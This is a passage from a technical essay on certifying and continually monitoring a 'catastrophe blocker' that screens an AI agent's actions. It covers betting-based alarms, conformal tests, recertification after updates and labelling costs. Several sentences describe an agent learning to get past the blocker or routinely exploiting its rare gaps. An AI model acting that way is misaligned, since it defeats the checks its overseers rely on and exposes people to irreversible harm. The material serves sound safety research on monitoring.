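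Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) show the effect in a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They drew zeros and ones with a true average of 0.6 and calculated a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong at that rate when they checked it once per sequence. When they recalculated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 draws, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

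One fix is to divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the repeated tests, giving less to each later one. This is valid but overly conservative, because successive tests share most of their data and the correction doesn't account for the overlap. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds corrected this way were looser at every sample size than a bound designed for continuous use.

### A bet against the certificate

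Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe a test that an operator can check after every case. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the miss rate is above the certified limit ε. Before each catastrophic proposal, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/ε, using only past outcomes. The outcome then multiplies the gambler's wealth by

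1 + λ × (z − ε)

where z is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most ε, this factor is at most 1 on average. No staking strategy can then make the gambler's expected wealth grow, so a large fortune is evidence against the certificate.

This wealth is an example of an e-process, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop and look. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a quantity can grow large:

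chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ ≤ δ

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. Expected wealth is still at most 1. If p is the probability of ever reaching 100, expected wealth is at least 100p, so p is at most 1%. This bound holds for any number of looks over an unlimited future, which makes the test anytime-valid.

In the running example, ε is 0.1%. A gambler who suspects that the miss rate has doubled does best with a stake of about 1, which doubles the wealth at each miss and reduces it by about 0.1% at each catch. For a suspected 21-fold rise, as in the earlier example of a new task, the best stake is about 20, which multiplies the wealth by 21 at each miss and reduces it by 2% at each catch. With either stake, an alarm set to sound when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding if the certificate is true.

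The guarantee holds even if proposals depend on one another or come from different distributions. For example, the agent may learn from every block and choose its next proposal accordingly.

### How many misses come before an alarm

The false-alarm guarantee says nothing about how quickly the test reacts to a real rise. Suppose the miss rate is now r times the certified limit and the gambler has guessed r correctly. Each miss adds ln r to the logarithm of the wealth. The catches between one miss and the next subtract about 1 − 1/r on average. The logarithm has to reach ln(100), or 4.6, so by an approximation due to the statistician Abraham Wald:

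expected misses before an alarm ≈ ln(100) / (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

At 100 catastrophic proposals a month, this gives:

| New miss rate | Misses before an alarm | Catastrophic proposals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (r = 2) | 24 | 11,900 | 10 years |
| 0.5% (r = 5) | 5.7 | 1,140 | 11 months |
| 1% (r = 10) | 3.3 | 330 | 3 months |
| 2.1% (r = 21) | 2.2 | 105 | 1 month |

The true averages are slightly higher, about 25 misses for r = 2 and 2.7 for r = 21, because the last miss usually takes the wealth above 100 rather than exactly to it. No other test that uses the same record of misses and catches and has the same false-alarm guarantee can average fewer misses than the formula gives.

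The test is therefore useful for detecting a large rise in the miss rate but nearly useless for detecting a small one. A gambler who doubles the stake with each miss needs at least seven misses to pass 100 and raise the alarm. A blocker whose miss rate has doubled averages 2.4 misses a year, so the chance of an alarm in the first year is about 1% at most.

An operator will not know r in advance. A gambler who bets on a 21-fold rise when the rate has only doubled will almost certainly lose nearly all the money in the long run, and may never raise the alarm. Splitting the initial money between a bet on a doubling and a bet on a 21-fold rise solves this with little extra delay. By the same approximation, the alarm then comes after at most about 27 misses if the rate doubles and 2.5 if it rises 21-fold.

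A long quiet period delays the alarm further. After a year without a miss, the gambler who bets on a 21-fold rise has less than a billionth of the initial money left. If the rate then jumps, it takes about 14 misses to raise the alarm. Timans and colleagues also find, in their analysis of delays, that the later a shift comes, the more evidence of safety the test has to overcome.

The operator can reduce this delay by opening new bets from time to time. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every case and raises the alarm when any test does. This version guarantees a minimum average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm. If a bet must reach 100 to raise the alarm, that average may be as short as 100 catastrophic proposals, or one month. To guarantee an average of at least ten years, each bet must reach 12,000. A 21-fold rise then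 takes at most about 4.5 misses to detect, whenever it starts.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows how to keep the stricter guarantee, which limits the chance of any false alarm over the system's lifetime. The gambler divides the initial money among all the bets, including future ones, in shares that add up to at most 1. For instance, the bet opened in month k could get a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). The bet opened after a year then starts with 1/182 and has to grow 18,200-fold. If misses occur at 21 times the certified rate, that takes about 4.7 misses, compared with 14 for a single old bet.

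### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Many shifts do no damage, and an alarm for every one of them would make the agent unusable. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in the error rate itself. Their procedure has three steps:

1. On held-out data from before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound on the original error rate.
2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower bound on the error rate in deployment, using a method that holds at all times at once.
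3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. An operator can also replace the upper bound with a fixed limit, which for a blocker would be the certified 0.1%.

They tested this on a small network trained to read clean handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, shifting the digits within the image consistently set off the alarm, although a person would find this the least disruptive distortion tested. Other distortions were easy to see but did little harm. In a second test, on photographs, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 5 points. How different the data look is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a shift does.

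When the data drift, their method tests the average error rate since deployment began, which can hide a late change. Suppose the blocker's miss rate is 0.05% for three years and then jumps to 2.1%. The average passes 0.1% only after another 90 catastrophic proposals, nearly a month later, and the test needs still more cases to establish that it has. The test also assumes that cases are independent, and an agent that repeats a successful trick would violate that assumption.

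Timans and colleagues' betting test has neither limitation, because it concerns the chance of an error at each moment, given the past. They tried it with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 10% allowance for false alarms. In one experiment, they mixed a growing share of foreign images into a classifier's input. In another, they trained a classifier on the first 11 years of a set of satellite images and tested it on the next five. A third used records of a ship's turbine as its compressor wore out. The betting test gave the fastest warnings of the methods that control false alarms. Watching the average error rate was sometimes faster but raised too many false alarms.

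These experiments cover gradual, natural change better than most in this field. But their error limit was 10%, which is 100 times the blocker's, and errors at that rate are common enough to give a test plenty of evidence within a few hundred cases.

### Scores that move before the blocker fails

A test that counts misses can react only after a miss, which may be too late for a catastrophe blocker. The scores of the proposals the blocker catches provide earlier evidence. If catastrophic proposals start to score just above the threshold, the blocker still stops them, but the certificate is already in doubt.

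In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on scores. Their system, also called WATCH, ranks each new case's score among earlier ones to get p, the share of scores at least as unusual. If the cases are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each value is independent of the ones before it. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + b × (p − 0.5), where b is −1, 0 or 1. With b = −1, the gambler profits if unusual scores become more common. Ville's inequality applies as before.

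In the running example, suppose a tenth of catastrophic proposals are now of a new kind, and all of these score in the range of the lowest 1% of certified proposals. The share of catastrophic proposals in that range rises from 1% to 10.9%. A gambler who bets on exactly this change would reach 100 after about 30 catastrophic proposals, or nine days. If the blocker misses a fifth of the new kind, it would have missed fewer than one proposal on average by then, compared with nearly three for a test that counts only misses.

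But harmless changes in the scores also set off such an alarm. WATCH therefore tries to adapt before raising one. A second gambler bets only on changes in the inputs, ignoring the labels. When that gambler's wealth passes a set level, WATCH starts reweighting the old cases by an estimated likelihood ratio, as Tibshirani and colleagues proposed. The main gambler then bets that the reweighted data still don't match the new cases. If the reweighting works, the main gambler stops winning and there is no alarm; otherwise, the alarm goes off.

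Which of the two gamblers have won also gives a rough diagnosis. If both have, the inputs have probably moved too far for reweighting to correct, but if only the main one has, the cause is probably a concept shift.

In a test on medical spending records, Prinster and colleagues introduced a mild shift after 500 of 3,000 cases. The standard conformal test raised an unnecessary alarm, but WATCH did not. WATCH's prediction intervals also narrowed while still containing the true value at the intended 90% rate. On small photographs with increasing brightness distortion, WATCH adapted to the milder levels and raised the alarm at the most severe.

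They also measured how many cases passed between a harmful concept shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% lifetime false alarms | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% lifetime false alarms | WATCH, average run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
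| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster under the lifetime guarantee. Under the looser guarantee, it was only slightly faster on two datasets and no faster on the bicycle hire data. Most of the speedup therefore depends on which kind of false alarm the operator wants to limit.

Podkopaev and Ramdas had reported less favourable results for the standard conformal tests that WATCH builds on. In their simulations, these tests reliably detected only sharp drifts. They responded in much the same way to slow drifts whether or not the drifts were harmful, and over time the shifted data could become the baseline for later cases. The two sets of results are compatible because WATCH's delays were measured from a definite changepoint. An agent whose training gradually moves it towards the blocker's errors would produce a shift more like the slow drift.

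WATCH's 1% limit on false alarms also doesn't strictly cover an agent that keeps training, because such an agent usually depends on the order of its experience. The theorem behind the limit allows each new case to depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper contained a false version of this theorem, which Prinster and colleagues corrected after finding a counterexample with three observations. They say the error does not affect their experiments, where the condition on order holds automatically.

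### Presuming danger until a threshold is certified

An operator who uses any of these tests assumes that the blocker is safe until the evidence shows harm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead presents a method that withholds every output of a model until the evidence shows that releasing some of them is safe.

They have in mind an organisation such as a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model and updates it every week. An automatic verifier checks each answer, and a contract limits the share of released answers that fail the check to α, for instance 5%. The method gives each answer a score for how unsure the model is and considers 15 possible thresholds. Each threshold has its own gambler, who bets that the failure rate among the answers it would release is below α. Each such answer multiplies that gambler's wealth by

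1 − λ × (e − α)

where e is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes. If the failure rate is α or more, the wealth is not expected to grow, so a fortune is evidence of safety. When the wealth passes a set level, the method certifies the threshold. It then uses the most permissive certified threshold, or releases nothing if there is none. To gather this evidence the verifier has to check withheld answers too. A blocker's operator could do the same by having people label blocked proposals, although an agent that has everything blocked may not propose what it otherwise would.

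The guarantee is that, with high probability and at all times at once, the failure rate among released answers is at most α, plus an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks as more answers are released. It depends on four assumptions:

- The verifier's verdict is the right definition of failure.
- The model and the scorer change only between rounds, so that each bet uses past information alone.
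- Looser thresholds have higher failure rates.
- A threshold that has become safe stays safe, apart from a limited amount of drift.

The last assumption brings back the presumption of safety, because in the basic version a threshold that has earned its certificate keeps it for good. Timans and colleagues note that reversed tests of this kind give lasting assurance only if the distribution doesn't change. For a changing distribution, Khosravi and Huo offer a version that cancels all certificates and restarts testing on a fixed schedule. After each restart, a threshold needs about 100 to 400 rounds of new evidence to regain its certificate. They suggest restarting every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, or every 200 to 500 if the model changes quickly. At the shortest intervals, the system could spend most of its time waiting for a certificate.

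The tests used models that kept learning during deployment. After every 100 questions, the model was trained further on its own correct answers. The five combinations of model and subject produced 10,300 answers. Failure rates before filtering ranged from 19% to about 50%, and the limits on the failure rate among released answers ranged from 15% to 40%. In 100 replays, the method never exceeded the limit after the first 500 rounds, and it released at least half of the answers. Conformal methods calibrated once in advance mostly stayed within the limit but usually released far fewer answers. Most methods that adapt the threshold online exceeded the limit in several settings.

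This is the most direct evidence that such a test can work while a model changes. It is weaker than it looks from the number of replays, because Khosravi and Huo lengthened the streams by repeating the recorded answers in shuffled order, and shuffling removes drift. They also arranged recorded answers in 16 deliberately difficult orders. The limit held in all 160 runs, but the method released nothing in 9 of the 16 settings. The paper's summary says the method released answers in every setting, which is not true of these nine.

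### What each burden of proof costs when misses are rare

To certify a miss rate of at most 0.1% without earlier evidence, a gambler can start with a wealth of 1 and bet all of it on each catch. Every catch multiplies the wealth by 1/0.999, and a single miss reduces it to zero. Reaching 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 catches in a row. The original certificate came from the same calculation, since 0.999^3000 is about 1/20.

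Khosravi and Huo's own staking rule would be much slower here. It sets the stake in proportion to the observed margin of safety, which cannot exceed 0.1% when the limit is 0.1%. Even with no misses, the wealth for one threshold would take about three million catastrophic proposals to reach 20. The rule suits limits of 5% to 40%. An operator with a stricter limit would have to choose larger stakes in advance, which the theory allows.

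With the best stakes, an operator who presumes danger loses two and a half years of the agent's work, unless the developers can simulate the 3,000 catastrophic proposals that the test needs. An operator who presumes safety can keep the agent running, but may suffer 24 catastrophes over ten years before learning that the miss rate has doubled. A test that raises no alarm does little to rule out such an increase. After a year without a miss, 1,200 catches give a 95% upper bound of 0.25% on the miss rate, which is two and a half times the certified figure.

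The two burdens of proof suit different changes. If the operator retrains the agent or gives it a new kind of task, the original evidence no longer applies, and there is a good case for presuming danger until someone has certified the blocker again. With slow drift, no known event tells the operator when to recertify, and presuming danger all the time would mean never using the agent. A continual test is therefore the practical choice for unannounced changes, preferably one that bets on scores as well as misses.

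### What an alarm should trigger

Anyone who learns that the blocker missed a catastrophe should investigate without waiting for an alarm. But one miss does not show that the certificate is false, since a blocker with a true miss rate of 0.1% will probably have at least one in a year. The alarm tests only whether the stated bound is still believable. If it isn't, nobody should keep using it to justify the agent's permissions.

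Withdrawing the certificate therefore has to change what the agent may do, and the operator should decide how before deployment. At 21 times the certified miss rate, each month of discussion means another two misses on average. The main options are human review, a stricter threshold and a halt.

People cannot review every action, because a million actions a month is 23 a minute, day and night. They could review a small class of actions, such as payments or exports of customer records, which works if the blocker's misses fall within that class.

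A stricter threshold is quick to apply, but its effect is uncertain. An operator can use the certification set to count how many of the old catastrophic proposals it would stop, but the set may contain none of the new kind. Timans and colleagues track many thresholds at once and keep a list of those the evidence has not yet ruled out. Even the strictest threshold on the list may be unsafe, because a threshold can stay there simply because there is too little evidence against it. Their false-alarm guarantee also applies to each threshold separately, so it does not cover an operator's choice among them.

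A halt is the only option certain to prevent further misses. It also stops new proposals, so the operator learns nothing more from deployment about what went wrong.

These methods don't repair the blocker. The alarm shows that the miss rate has probably exceeded 0.1% at some point, but not why, or what the rate is now. An estimate of the new rate based on the misses that set off the alarm tends to be too high, because the test stops when misses happen to come close together. Podkopaev and Ramdas say their method addresses when to consider retraining a model, and Timans and colleagues leave updating the model to future work.

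If the operator finds that all the misses came from one new task, a simple rule can ban that task. The remaining catastrophic proposals may then resemble the certification set again, and if they do, the old bound applies to them. If the overseer's standard has changed, or the agent has learned to get past the blocker, no such rule will restore the old conditions, and the developers need new labelled examples and a new certificate. The test and its allowance for false alarms restart with each new certificate, so ten certificates in succession, each with a 1% allowance, can have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

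## Certifying again after every change

Under a strict rule from safety engineering, a certificate covers one version of a system in one range of uses, and it lapses when either changes. Developers who follow this rule certify a blocker again after every update to the agent and every new kind of task. They don't have to limit the shift or estimate likelihood ratios, but they need a new supply of catastrophic examples each time.

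The certificate should state the range of tasks it covers, because the same system can be far less reliable on one task than on another. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gives each model-task pair its own "reliability level", based on how often the model's most frequent answer is right. The small language model GPT-4.1-nano had a level of 89.8% on school mathematics and 66.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

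### The operational profile

A nuclear reactor's protection system has much the same job as a blocker. It does nothing most of the time, but it has to shut the reactor down when a dangerous incident occurs. Engineers call such an incident a demand. For a blocker, a demand is a catastrophic proposal, and a failure on demand is a miss.

At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 attaches to this kind of claim. The tests must be independent and have the same distribution as real demands, and the testers must be able to recognise any failure. There must also be more than 100 tests and no failures. After any failure, the engineers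 correct the software and restart the tests from zero.

The condition about the distribution refers to the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in use. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop says a main problem with reliability testing is that test results depend on one profile.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust the bound when the profile changes. Suppose class i makes up a share p_i of demands in use, has n_i tests without a failure, and has an unknown failure rate q_i. The chance of seeing no failures in any class is about exp(−Σ n_i q_i). At 95% confidence, this leaves all combinations of failure rates with Σ n_i q_i below about 3. The worst combination puts the whole 3 on the class with the fewest tests relative to its use, which gives:

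bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of p_i / n_i

In their example, 3,000 tests without a failure cover five classes, with 6 tests (0.2%) in the rarest. If the profile in use matches the tests, the bound is 0.1%, as in the running example. If the rarest class's share grows by ten percentage points, the exact bound rises to 4%. A margin based on total variation distance would give 10.1% for the same shift, because it doesn't use the six tests.

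The remedy is to add tests where the profile is uncertain. With 300 more tests of the rare class, the worst bound for a ten-point shift is only about 2.3 times the original. With 300 more tests of every class, the original bound holds for any shift in which no class grows by more than ten points. For a blocker, 3,000 examples of each known kind of catastrophe, or 60,000 examples for 20 kinds, would give a 0.1% bound for any mix of those kinds.

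This handles changing frequencies better than a general safety margin does, but it requires a complete list of kinds. If a kind has no tests, the bound has to be calculated as if the blocker misses every case of it. The examples within each kind must also stay representative. A retrained agent might delete the same backups as before but use a script that is new to the blocker.

Bishop's earlier method adjusts the bound based on how often each segment of a program's code runs under the new profile. It is little help for a typical neural blocker, which runs the same computation on every input.

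The tasks people give to agents change faster than reactor incidents do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5, added in August 2025, succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

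### How approved updates can make a system worse

Testing every update is not enough if each test only compares the new version with the previous one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for software that diagnoses patients. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only fixed algorithms and reviewed each update separately. Feng, Emerson and Simon asked what would happen if an automatic rule approved the updates instead.

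Drug regulators already knew about bio-creep, in which a series of small losses can add up to a large one when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last approved one.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a rule for approving updates to a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity both started at about 79%. A blocker with those rates would miss about 21% of catastrophic proposals and stop about 21% of acceptable actions. The rule approved an update if tests showed it was better than the current version on one measure and at most five points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing versions that gained a little on one measure and lost twice as much on the other. After about nine approved updates, both measures had fallen to about 72%.

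A rule that compared each update with every previously approved version prevented the decline and kept both measures at about 78%. But its guarantee assumes that the patients don't change. In another simulation, conditions varied so much that the better of two versions could later become the worse one. There, the rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while keeping the first version would have given 77%.

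A blocker's developers can avoid bio-creep by testing every version against the same 0.1% limit. If they instead let each weekly version be 0.02 percentage points worse than the last, the miss rate could reach 1.1% in a year.

### Choosing blockers with one certification set

To save examples, the developers might test each new blocker on the existing certification set. Suppose a new version misses 2 of the 3,000 examples. The developers add those two to its training data, and the next version stops all 3,000. The added training may have fixed only those two cases, so the result is no longer evidence of a miss rate below 0.1%.

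This can happen even if nobody trains on the certification set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes the well-known problem of people testing many predictors on the same held-out data and reporting only the best one.

One solution is to tell the developers only whether each version passed. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues built this into a tool that automatically tests every new version of a model (*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, 2019). H tests can produce at most 2^H histories of passes and failures. If the developers learn nothing else about the test set, their next version can depend on it only through that history. Dividing the allowed probability of error by 2^H therefore covers every version they might submit.

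Even after this division, the number of examples needed stays manageable because it depends only on the logarithm of the allowed chance of error. Suppose the developers fix each blocker's threshold in advance and pass a version only if it stops every example. To test 52 versions against a 0.1% limit, with at most a 5% chance of passing any unsafe one, they need (52 × ln 2 + ln 20)/0.001, or about 39,000 examples. Renggli and colleagues' tool raises an alarm when a test set has reached its planned number of uses. The developers can then use the old set for development, but they need a new one for testing.

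Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, call this correction too conservative when most updates are good. In their methods, when a version passes, its share of the allowed error is added to that of later versions. The developers could even test each version with the full 5% error allowance, as long as every earlier version had passed. The original 3,000 examples would then be enough until the first failure. The first unsafe version tested this way would have at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it failed, no further versions could be tested under this allowance.

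Even a good blocker, however, is likely to fail sometimes. One with a true miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, has a 26% chance of missing at least one of 3,000 examples. The developers would therefore have to keep some of the allowed error in reserve. In tests by Feng, Pennello and colleagues, their methods kept the rate of bad approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

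These savings are useful when the developers update the blocker but the agent and its tasks stay the same. They don't help when the agent changes, because the old examples may no longer be representative. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't detect this kind of drift.

### An error budget for weekly updates

Suppose the developers update the agent every week and certify the blocker each time on 3,000 fresh examples, with the threshold at the lowest score. As before, each certificate has a 5% chance of being false. Over 52 independent certificates, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

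To keep the total at 5%, the developers can give each new certificate a smaller share of the allowed error. One way is to allow the j-th certificate an error of

5% × 6 / (π² × j²)

The sum of 1/j² over all whole numbers is π²/6, so the shares add up to 5% however long the series lasts. The number of examples for each certificate is the logarithm of 1/error divided by −ln(0.999):

| Certificate | Allowed error | Examples without a miss |
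|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 3,500 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 8,100 |
| 52nd | 0.0011% | 11,400 |
| All 52 together | just under 5% | 494,000 |

Deployment supplies 1,200 catastrophic proposals a year, so one year of certificates would use up more than 400 years of proposals.

If the developers know there will be exactly 52 certificates, they can use the 5% more efficiently by dividing it equally, but they still need about 361,000 examples. Even if they ignore the accumulating error and use 3,000 examples each time, they need 156,000, or 130 years of proposals. Updating less often saves more examples. With the original budget, monthly updates would need about 82,000 examples in the first year, and a single update would need 3,500.

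The developers might also carry some evidence over from one version to the next. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* derives bounds for a new system from the failure-free records of both the new system and an older one. The derivation needs evidence that the new system is at least as reliable as the old one. For a blocker, the developers would have to show that the updated agent's catastrophic proposals are no harder to catch than the old agent's, and the update puts that in doubt.

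### Fewer catastrophes, fewer examples

Safer agents make catastrophic examples harder to collect. Saunders and colleagues express the cost as a formula:

labelling time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In the Pong experiment, a person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation. The new agent caused one catastrophe in every 166 observations, so labelling enough observations to find 120 catastrophes took about four hours. At the trained agent's rate of one in 100,000, it would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling.

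They expect the problem to be worse in games where dangers appear late. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. A person would need at least a year to watch all those frames.

The agent in the running example takes 10,000 actions for every catastrophic proposal, so finding 3,000 catastrophic proposals would mean labelling 30 million actions. At 0.8 seconds per action, that would take one person 278 days without a break, and a tool call probably takes longer to judge than a frame of Pong. More people could share the labelling, but they would still have to wait for the agent to take all those actions.

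If catastrophic proposals become ten times rarer, a blocker with ten times the miss rate lets through just as many per month. A 1% bound on the miss rate would then give the same protection as a 0.1% bound did before, and it needs only 300 examples instead of 3,000. Each example takes ten times as long to find, so the total labelling time stays the same.

This works as long as the agent stays careful. But developers install a blocker partly in case it does not, and even the trained Pong agent sometimes lapsed. A looser bound would make the blocker weakest as a backup when the agent lapses.

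### Manufactured examples

Instead of waiting for catastrophic examples, developers can generate them. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively and so run into many catastrophes early on, or agents that train in a simulation to seek them out. People can also write dangerous proposals by hand. With any of these methods, the developers know that most examples are catastrophic before anyone labels them, which removes most of the labelling work.

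The demands at Sizewell B were simulated too, so safety engineers accept simulated examples in principle. But they can list the kinds of incident that a reactor's protection system must handle, and they know the right response, because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down. The catastrophes that a tool-using agent could cause are much harder to list. Many also involve people, and Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks.

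A manufactured set can therefore have enough examples and still differ from what the deployed agent will propose. People write the catastrophes they can think of, and an agent trained to seek out catastrophes will propose the ones it found easiest to reach. Making the examples unusually difficult helps if they are harder to catch than the deployed agent's proposals, but the developers would also have to show that they are.

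The developers can partly check the manufactured set by looking through the catastrophic proposals from deployment for any kind it lacks. With weekly updates, each version of the agent makes about 23 catastrophic proposals. Even if all 23 are of familiar kinds, the 95% upper bound on the share of unfamiliar ones is 12%, and the blocker might miss all of those. If the developers went a year without updates and found nothing unfamiliar among 1,200 proposals, the bound would still be 0.25%, and it would hold only if the agent's tasks had also stayed the same.

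## The case against relying on a statistical certificate

Safety margins, reweighting, continual tests and recertification are all meant to keep a bound on the miss rate true. Sceptics object that even a true bound is the wrong kind of assurance. In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. A miss rate of 0.1% does not meet that standard, because at that rate the blocker in the running example would probably let through at least one catastrophic proposal in a year, even without distribution shift.

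A rare gap in the blocker also barely affects an average over past cases, but an agent that gains from the blocker's misses can learn to exploit that gap routinely, as the Road Runner agent did. Sceptics therefore want safety to depend on something other than future cases resembling past ones.

### When retraining can absorb a shift

The objection does not apply in low-stakes settings, where distribution shift does little harm. Christiano describes these in a later essay, *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. For example, if customers start asking about a new product, an agent that drafts routine replies will write worse drafts until its developers retrain it on the new questions, but those drafts will do little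 harm in total.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers have retrained the system on a given case. Over T decisions, the system should lose at most a constant multiple of

ρ × k × √T

compared with a system that does what its developers want. Suppose a bad draft costs at most a dollar, the delay is 100 decisions, and the constant is 1. Over a million drafts, the limit is $100,000, or ten cents a draft. Over a hundred million drafts, it is one cent a draft. But if one decision can bankrupt the company, ρ is the value of the whole company, and the formula allows a loss of 100,000 times that value. It then limits nothing. The long-run average guarantees of recalibration fail in high-stakes settings for the same reason.

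Even in low-stakes settings, the formula is a goal that has not been proved for neural networks. The standard proof needs convex losses, which have no false minimum where training can get stuck. Neural networks' losses are not convex, but Christiano expects a similar result on heuristic grounds. He also assumes that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

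A blocker's false blocks are usually low-stakes, so an operator can let their rate drift for a month and then correct it. But misses are high-stakes, because if the blocker allows an action that deletes a company's only copy of its records, retraining the blocker does not bring them back.

### Asking a person in unfamiliar situations

An agent that cannot safely learn from its own catastrophes might learn from a person who knows how to avoid them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who then shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see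 whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

As the run gets longer, the agent's chance of getting through it should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks should fall towards zero. Instead of exchangeability, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization":

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ is the payoff, and L is a constant. If the agent is in situation x and copies the mentor's action from a similar situation x′, the chance of a catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

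This assumption is not enough by itself. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in another.

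For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1, at least 90% of the sections never get a question. The agent has to guess in those sections and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 0.0025%, but with 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The situations in this proof are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the failure doesn't require any distribution shift.

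The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in ordinary online learning. The agent learns from the mentor's answers which action to suggest. It then compares the current situation with past ones in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If none is similar enough, the agent asks again. Otherwise it takes the suggested action. Learning limits the number of errors, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one, so the total added risk can go to zero. One version of the theorem holds even when an adversary chooses every situation, which no certificate based on exchangeability allows.

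*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward where some actions are irreversible. It compares a full run by the agent with a full run by the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a state it can't recover from keeps falling behind for the rest of the run. Even by this measure, the average loss per step of the paper's agent and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

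The share of steps on which the system asks a question may go to zero extremely slowly. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on that share after T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound is 3% after a million steps for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. Reducing it to 1% for n = 10 would take 10^44 steps, and numerical representations of text usually have hundreds of dimensions. These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of existing examples could improve them significantly.

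The agent also has to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm computes distances perfectly, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases. Building such a detector is a major open problem. In the paper's X-ray example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will treat two very different cases as alike. Computer commands have many such jumps. For example, deleting a folder called "backup_old" may be routine, while deleting one called "backup" is a disaster.

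An imperfect detector can still help. In the earlier example, a new kind of task raised the miss rate to 2.1%. If a detector flagged 95% of the new catastrophic proposals as unfamiliar and a person always judged those correctly, the miss rate would fall to about 0.19%, provided the detector's errors were independent of the blocker's. If the detector flagged 1% of all actions, people would have to review 10,000 a month. At a minute each, the reviews would take 167 hours, roughly one full-time job.

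The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, since it compares the agent with what the mentor would have done. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no available mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### Exact rules on facts a program can check

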